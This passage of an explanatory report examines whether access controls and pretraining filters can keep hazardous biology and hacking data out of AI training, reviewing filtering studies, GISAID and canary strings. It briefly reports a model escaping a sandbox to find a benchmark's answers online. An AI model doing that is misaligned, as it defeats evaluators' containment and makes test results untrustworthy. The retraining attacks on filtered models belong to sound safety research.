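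The most accurate news made up less than half a percent of the text, so a corpus can lose nearly half of that news and still look much the same. The test scores don't measure political slant, and neither team trained models to see whether this change affects it. Developers worried about slant could give the remaining reputable sources more weight, as they already do with high-quality text.

### Who bears the cost

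Obeying robots.txt has so far reduced general ability only slightly, at least in small models. Most websites have not refused, and much of the content on those that have is available elsewhere. The loss may grow if refusals spread from large publishers to the small sites that now supply similar content. The simulation that removed 1,158 news publishers tested only part of that scenario, because it kept the blogs that repost their articles.

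None of these experiments tested a model on events that took place after its sources refused, so the effect on recent knowledge is largely unknown. A developer that respects rules only at the time of each crawl keeps a forum's threads from 2019 but loses those from 2026, so its model may know how to repair an old washing machine but not a new one. Chatbots can make up for this by looking up current pages, so refusing search and user-request crawlers limits their access to recent facts more than refusing training does.

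Small developers have fewer ways to replace the data they lose. Many depend on Common Crawl, so a site that blocks CCBot to keep its text from OpenAI also withholds that text from universities and startups. OpenAI may have its own older copy, or a licence that smaller companies cannot afford.

Obeying refusals is cheap by comparison. The Swiss researchers have published their filtering tools, and the files a developer must collect are small. Their results on medicine suggest that a small developer could train on compliant data first, then buy a narrow specialist collection for the last stage. This would cost much less than licensing everything from the start, though the evidence for the approach is a gain of about two points on two tests.

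## Whether access conditions could keep hazardous data out of training

When Swiss researchers removed the 8 percent of text that sites had refused to let developers train on, the scores of their small models barely changed. This suggests that developers can respect refusals without losing much performance. But refusals may also do little to keep a model from learning something dangerous, since a model that loses some websites will probably learn most of the same things from the rest.

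Some data could teach a model dangerous skills, such as how to make a virus spread more easily or how to write an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to take over a computer. If a model trains on a safety test's questions and answers, its score on that test no longer shows what it can do, and its developer may misjudge the risk of releasing it. The owner of a website or database could try to keep both kinds of data out of training, or decide who may train on them.

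### Training without the hazardous text

The best evidence on whether missing text makes a model less dangerous comes from developers who filter their own data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, worked on biology. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained several language models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from an ordinary web corpus, and the others from versions without text related to biological weapons. The filter worked in three steps:

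1. A language model read 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and drew up a blocklist of terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92 percent contained too few to raise concern and stayed in.
3. The strong version of the filter discarded all the rest. The weak version differed only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, where a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and reinstated those it scored as harmless.

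The classifier reinstated nearly half of the documents it reviewed, which suggests that the blocklist alone would remove a good deal of ordinary science. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used in training.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions on knowledge that relates to biological weapons but is harmless itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

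The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. Resistance to this matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training on harmful text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, an attack that took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful text, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

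The filtered models could still use hazardous text supplied in a prompt. They did well on 1,000 new questions about hazardous biology when O'Brien and colleagues gave them passages containing the answers. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage gains little from the model, though a model could still help by explaining it.

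O'Brien and colleagues' strong topic filter removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training, about the same share as the Swiss researchers' robots.txt filter removed from their English text. The topic filter took away a particular kind of knowledge because it removed every flagged document, whichever site it came from. The robots.txt filter removed some sites' text on every subject but kept other sites' text on the same subjects.

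Anthropic has tested a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one with the text a classifier had flagged and one without it. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points that the unfiltered model scored above chance, which is the 33 percent reduction that Chen and colleagues report. The absolute drop was small, and the unfiltered model knew little about the subject to begin with. The researchers left for future work the question of whether retraining could undo the effect.

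Chen and colleagues' work on classifiers suggests that a definition of hazardous text can do well in tests and still fail as a filter. They compared six methods on examples written by a language model. The most accurate was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of harmful content, but this was too expensive to run over a whole corpus. They instead used it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the filter failed because real web pages differ too much from the invented examples and because harm is hard to specify in a short description.

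Results on small models may understate the effect of filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents to keep models from learning medicine, and found that filtering worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, it slowed learning in medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power.

Results for hacking in a much larger model are less encouraging. In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed data about cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from success and failure, but kept general coding tasks. Moonshot also trained a version without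 these cuts, which allows a direct comparison. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the share of tasks each version solved on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
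| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a demanding test in which the model receives the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint and the finished program. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3.

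Part of the explanation is that Moonshot cut the data late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking skill may also be harder to leave out than facts about a particular virus, because it draws on ordinary programming. Maier reports that Moonshot had not set out to teach hacking and that the ability grew along with general training on code.

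In each of these experiments, a developer chose what to remove from its own corpus, so none of them tested the effect of a website's refusal. They show that missing data can matter when most of the material on a subject is missing, especially when the subject consists of specialist facts.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar results from developers of biological models, which are trained on genetic and protein sequences. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus tests when its developers excluded viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was poor at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function, because its training data left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. But some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 further on human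 viruses, which made it better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus could escape immunity.

Leaving hazardous data out of training therefore protects much less if the data is easy to get. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) likewise notes that other people can retrain a model on omitted data that remains on the web. To prevent this, control at the source would have to stop them from getting the data.

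### GISAID's access agreement

Laboratories around the world submit genetic sequences of influenza viruses, the COVID-19 virus and others to GISAID, a non-profit database. Use is free but not anonymous. According to GISAID's registration page, users have to prove who they are and accept an access agreement before they receive personal credentials. They may not share sequences with unregistered colleagues or put them on a server that others can reach.

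Under GISAID's (2011) agreement for its influenza database, a user's rights end automatically on any breach, and disputes with users go to arbitration in Germany. The rules are meant to protect the laboratories that submit data, which might otherwise withhold sequences until they had published their own results. Users must credit those laboratories and try to collaborate with them. The agreement does not mention AI training, so a registered user could probably train a model on the sequences and publish it, unless GISAID persuaded an arbitrator that publishing the model also distributed the data.

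GISAID does enforce its terms. Its *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) describes four users who lost their data feeds, which GISAID supplies in bulk under a separate agreement. One had shared personal credentials with others. Another had promised to display only summary figures on COVID-19 variants, but ran a website that let visitors download details of more than 17 million viruses, and then published an interface that gave anonymous access to them. This is GISAID's account, and some of the users have said publicly that it cut them off without justification.

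The case of the 17 million viruses shows how an access agreement can fail. GISAID knew who had received the feed but could not know who had copied the data from the website. Those people had not accepted any terms, and neither has a developer who gets a forum's posts from Common Crawl.

After a breach, GISAID also depends on users' word that they have deleted its data. GISAID's *Individual Two redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026) contains a letter to the developer of a variant tracker who had once let 46 days pass between downloads. GISAID ended the agreement and asked the developer to delete the data and confirm the deletion. GISAID's *Individual One redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026) contains the same request to a user whose credentials others had been using, and to everyone that user had given access. GISAID had issued the credentials under a March 2020 agreement and sent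 this request in January 2026.

The controls have also slowed legitimate work. During the pandemic, Science's *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* reported that a researcher named Hinrichs, who built family trees of the virus, had lost access to two convenient bulk files. Hinrichs had to download sequences 10,000 at a time, mostly without the accompanying information, so the trees fell behind. A dozen scientists complained to the journal about their dealings with GISAID.

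GISAID's rules would do little to stop someone determined to misuse its data. It gives access regardless of scientific credentials, so registration identifies users but doesn't screen them by their intended use.

### Graded access to biological data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose a system for hazardous data called Biosecurity Data Levels. It sorts data about pathogens by what an AI model could learn from it and sets stricter access conditions at higher levels. Members of the team also published the idea in the journal *Science* in February 2026.

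| Level | What a model could learn | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything outside the levels below, which covers most biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Verified identity |
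| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause severe illness or resist immunity and drugs | Approved use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | What makes altered viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

A secure environment, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a trusted research environment, solves the problem GISAID had after it sent out its data. Researchers bring their code to the data, which stays on isolated machines, and someone checks each result before it leaves. The operator does not release the raw parameters of models trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, including OpenSAFELY in England. None of these systems handles large AI training runs, so the proposal would need secure facilities with far more computing power.

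The system is still a proposal, and enforcing it would require new law. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear classification rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, with a right of appeal. The rules would bind private companies as well as researchers with government grants.

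The proposal covers only newly created data, so data that is already public stays public. It also assumes that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do, as well as their sequences, to gain the most dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will function from sequences alone. If sequences are enough, level 1 would need much stricter conditions, even though many ordinary biologists use the data it covers.

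*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal from Bloomfield and colleagues, examines how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. But scientists most need to share data early, before anyone is sure that an outbreak is significant, so somebody would need the power to lift the restrictions within days or hours.

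### Gated datasets and canary strings

The maker of a dataset can set access conditions without waiting for a law. One way is to gate the dataset, so that people have to apply before they can download it. The collection of hazardous biology documents behind O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist is gated, and its makers share it with users who register.

This kind of gate controls only the initial download. The maker learns who took the collection, but nothing in the files stops a recipient from posting them elsewhere, and there is little public information on how often that happens. The collection includes published biology papers that people can read without it, so the gate mainly protects the experts' selection of which papers matter. That selection can help people build filters or defeat them. O'Brien and colleagues used the collection to build their filter and then to try to defeat it.

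Benchmark makers can also put a canary string, a long random code, in each file of a benchmark, often with a request to keep the file out of training data. AI developers can then find and delete those files with a simple text search. Outsiders can use the string as a partial check on the training data. If a model can complete the string when given the beginning, a document containing it was almost certainly in the training data, though that document might have been a discussion of the string rather than a benchmark file.

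Developers are not required to search their training data for canary strings, and searching does not always work. BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, carries a canary string, yet OpenAI found in 2023 that parts of it had got into GPT-4's training data and left BIG-bench out of its reported results. The string is also easy to lose, since a blog that quotes ten test questions will seldom include it, and a translated or reworded question has no fixed text to search for.

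Keeping a test's answers out of training data is no longer enough to protect the test, because models can look them up. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and found a benchmark's answers online. To prevent this, a test maker has to take the answers off the public web, which also stops other researchers from checking the test.

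### Five things a control would need

A control can keep hazardous material out of training only if it identifies the material, covers every copy, binds developers who do not care, and lets someone verify that it worked. It also needs an owner with a reason to use it.

Sites are poorly placed to identify hazards. If a member of the forum with the washing-machine post published working code that takes over an internet-connected washing machine, the moderators might see only another technical thread. If they did recognise the hazard, deleting the thread or putting it behind a login would be better than listing its address in robots.txt. A developer can run one classifier over text from every site, though with the errors that Chen and colleagues encountered.

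Copies are a larger difficulty. If *n* sites hold the same document and each closes it to crawlers with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one copy stays open is:

chance of an open copy = 1 − p^n

If ten sites each hold a copy of a file and each independently closes its copy with a probability of 0.9, the chance that at least one copy stays open is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. To bring that chance below 5 percent, each site would have to close its copy with a probability of about 99.5 percent. Real refusal rates are far lower. At 50 percent, close to the share of leading news sites that blocked OpenAI's crawlers in 2023, at least one copy would stay open 99.9 percent of the time. In practice, sites do not decide independently, and a public warning about a particular file might persuade most of them at once, which would improve the odds of keeping it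 out of training. But this calculation also leaves out archives such as Common Crawl, which could hold copies of their own.

A site cannot counteract the surviving copies by publishing decoy pages either. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately wrong biology to the training data and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the vocabulary.

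Verification is weak almost everywhere. A site's logs don't record copies made elsewhere. GISAID asks users to confirm that they have deleted data. Moonshot's comparison of a model trained with and without the cuts is more informative, and Maier suggests that others could ask all developers to report such a comparison. But only the developer can run it, and it measures the model's ability without showing which documents were in the training data.

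Most site owners also refuse AI crawlers to protect their traffic or to sell licences, rather than to keep hazardous data out of training. A hazardous page that attracts readers is worth money to them for both reasons. A deletion clause in a platform's licence doesn't give anyone a reason to delete a hazardous post. Test makers have a better reason to keep their material out of training, because a leaked test loses its value.

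| Control | Finds hazardous items | Covers copies | Binds careless developers | Can be verified | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt and terms | No | One site's own pages | Seldom | Partly, from server logs | Sites that want traffic or fees |
| Logins and blocks | No | One site's own pages | Partly | Partly, from server logs | The same sites |
| GISAID's agreement | No | Most COVID-19 sequences | Until a user passes on the data | Audits of registered users | Laboratories that submit data |
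| Graded access | Yes, by written rule | New data only | Yes, if it becomes law | Yes, inside secure environments | Biosecurity researchers |
| Gated datasets | Yes, an expert chose them | One collection | Until a user passes on the data | Only who downloaded | The dataset's makers |
| Canary strings | Only marked files | Copies that keep the string | No | Partly, if a model repeats the string | Test makers |
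| Developers' filtering | Yes, with errors | All copies that the filter catches | No | Only by the developer, unless it publishes its data | Developers worried about misuse |

No control that a site can apply alone meets more than one or two of the needs. Graded access comes closest, but it has only been proposed and would not restrict data that is already public.

### Whom refusals would bind

Refusals restrict careful developers more than careless ones. A company that obeys robots.txt, searches for canary strings and respects gated datasets keeps out hazardous material that another company can still get by buying text from a reseller. The careful company may also have the best monitoring on its product, so the hazardous ability could shift to models with weaker safeguards. Moonshot's results show how little one developer's restraint can achieve alone. Anyone who finds the trimmed K3.1 Pro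 too weak can download DeepSeek's open-weight model, which scored higher on the same test.

Access conditions that bind careful developers could still be worthwhile, because few people who want to misuse AI can train a large model from scratch, so most have to start from one that someone else has released. If the capable open models lack a kind of knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues' models do, they have to find the missing text and pay for much more training. This helps only if every strong open model was trained without the material. Evidence from Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that it also works better for biology than for hacking.

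Baptista quotes Moonshot's more modest aim of avoiding open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. By that standard a score of 81 percent is acceptable, because people can already get a stronger model elsewhere. But companies that run closed models can monitor users and suspend accounts, which Moonshot cannot do once someone has downloaded the files.

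Filtering and refusals may also remove good sources. A blocklist that catches the word "pathogen" will catch public health advice, and Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter hurt their models' performance most in ordinary chemistry and biology. When sites refuse access, what is lost depends on who owns the pages rather than what they contain. Reputable news outlets bar GPTBot far more often than unreliable ones, so a rush to refuse access over dangerous topics could leave a model with the rumours but not the corrections. O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter shows that a second check can recover much of the harmless material, but this isn't possible when a site refuses all access.

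The harm to defensive research is harder to avoid. Security teams need to read about software flaws to fix them, and vaccine researchers need to know how viruses escape immunity. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review, and a model trained on less material about exploits does this less well. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out AI research papers that describe how models could deceive or sabotage people. That might make a model less likely to do so, but it could also make it less useful to people who study the problem.

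Developers of closed models could reduce this drawback by keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model and storing it in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can search, as O'Brien and colleagues propose in a footnote. A filtered model can still use text supplied in its prompt, so a vaccine laboratory could have an assistant with access to the hazardous knowledge while other users could not, as long as the company vetted its users well. This would not help with open-weight models, since their users can attach any database they like.

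The case for controlling data at the source is strongest when the hazardous data is new, scarce and held by few. Experiments that show what a mutation does to a virus require skilled staff and expensive laboratories, whereas computing power is increasingly easy to rent. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Bioinfohazards* says the graded system would restrict about 1 percent of biological data. Such data can stay in few hands for years. GISAID says that the average country shares about 90 percent of its COVID-19 virus sequences only through its database. If a dataset has a single holder, who closes it with probability 0.9, the chance of an open copy falls from 65 percent to 10 percent.

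Access conditions offer no similar way to keep software flaws out of training. Companies publish flaws so that users will install the fix, and models learn to exploit them partly from ordinary code on millions of pages. Governments that want to limit AI hacking have therefore looked at tools as well as data. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that search for vulnerabilities, according to Baptista.

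Private rules alone are unlikely to hold even for concentrated data, because the holder can change its policy, sell the collection or close down. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, argue for public rules along the whole chain from data producers to developers. They acknowledge that data is hard to control, since people can copy it at no cost to the holder and machines can increasingly generate more of it. Their proposals include:

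- filtering of malicious content from training data;
- reports by developers and data vendors on the datasets they use or sell;
- checks by vendors on who their customers are;
- canary tokens in producers' data.

Customer checks would apply to data resellers, which a site's own terms seldom reach. Reports would give regulators something to verify, but they would need more detail than the summaries the AI Act requires, which might omit a small file of virus measurements.

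Public rules also have gaps. US biosafety guidelines for genetic research bind only institutions that receive funding from the National Institutes of Health, so much of the private sector relies on voluntary commitments. For that reason, Bloomfield and colleagues want data rules to cover everyone. They concede that the system will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules, since a dataset that one country restricts can be hosted in another.
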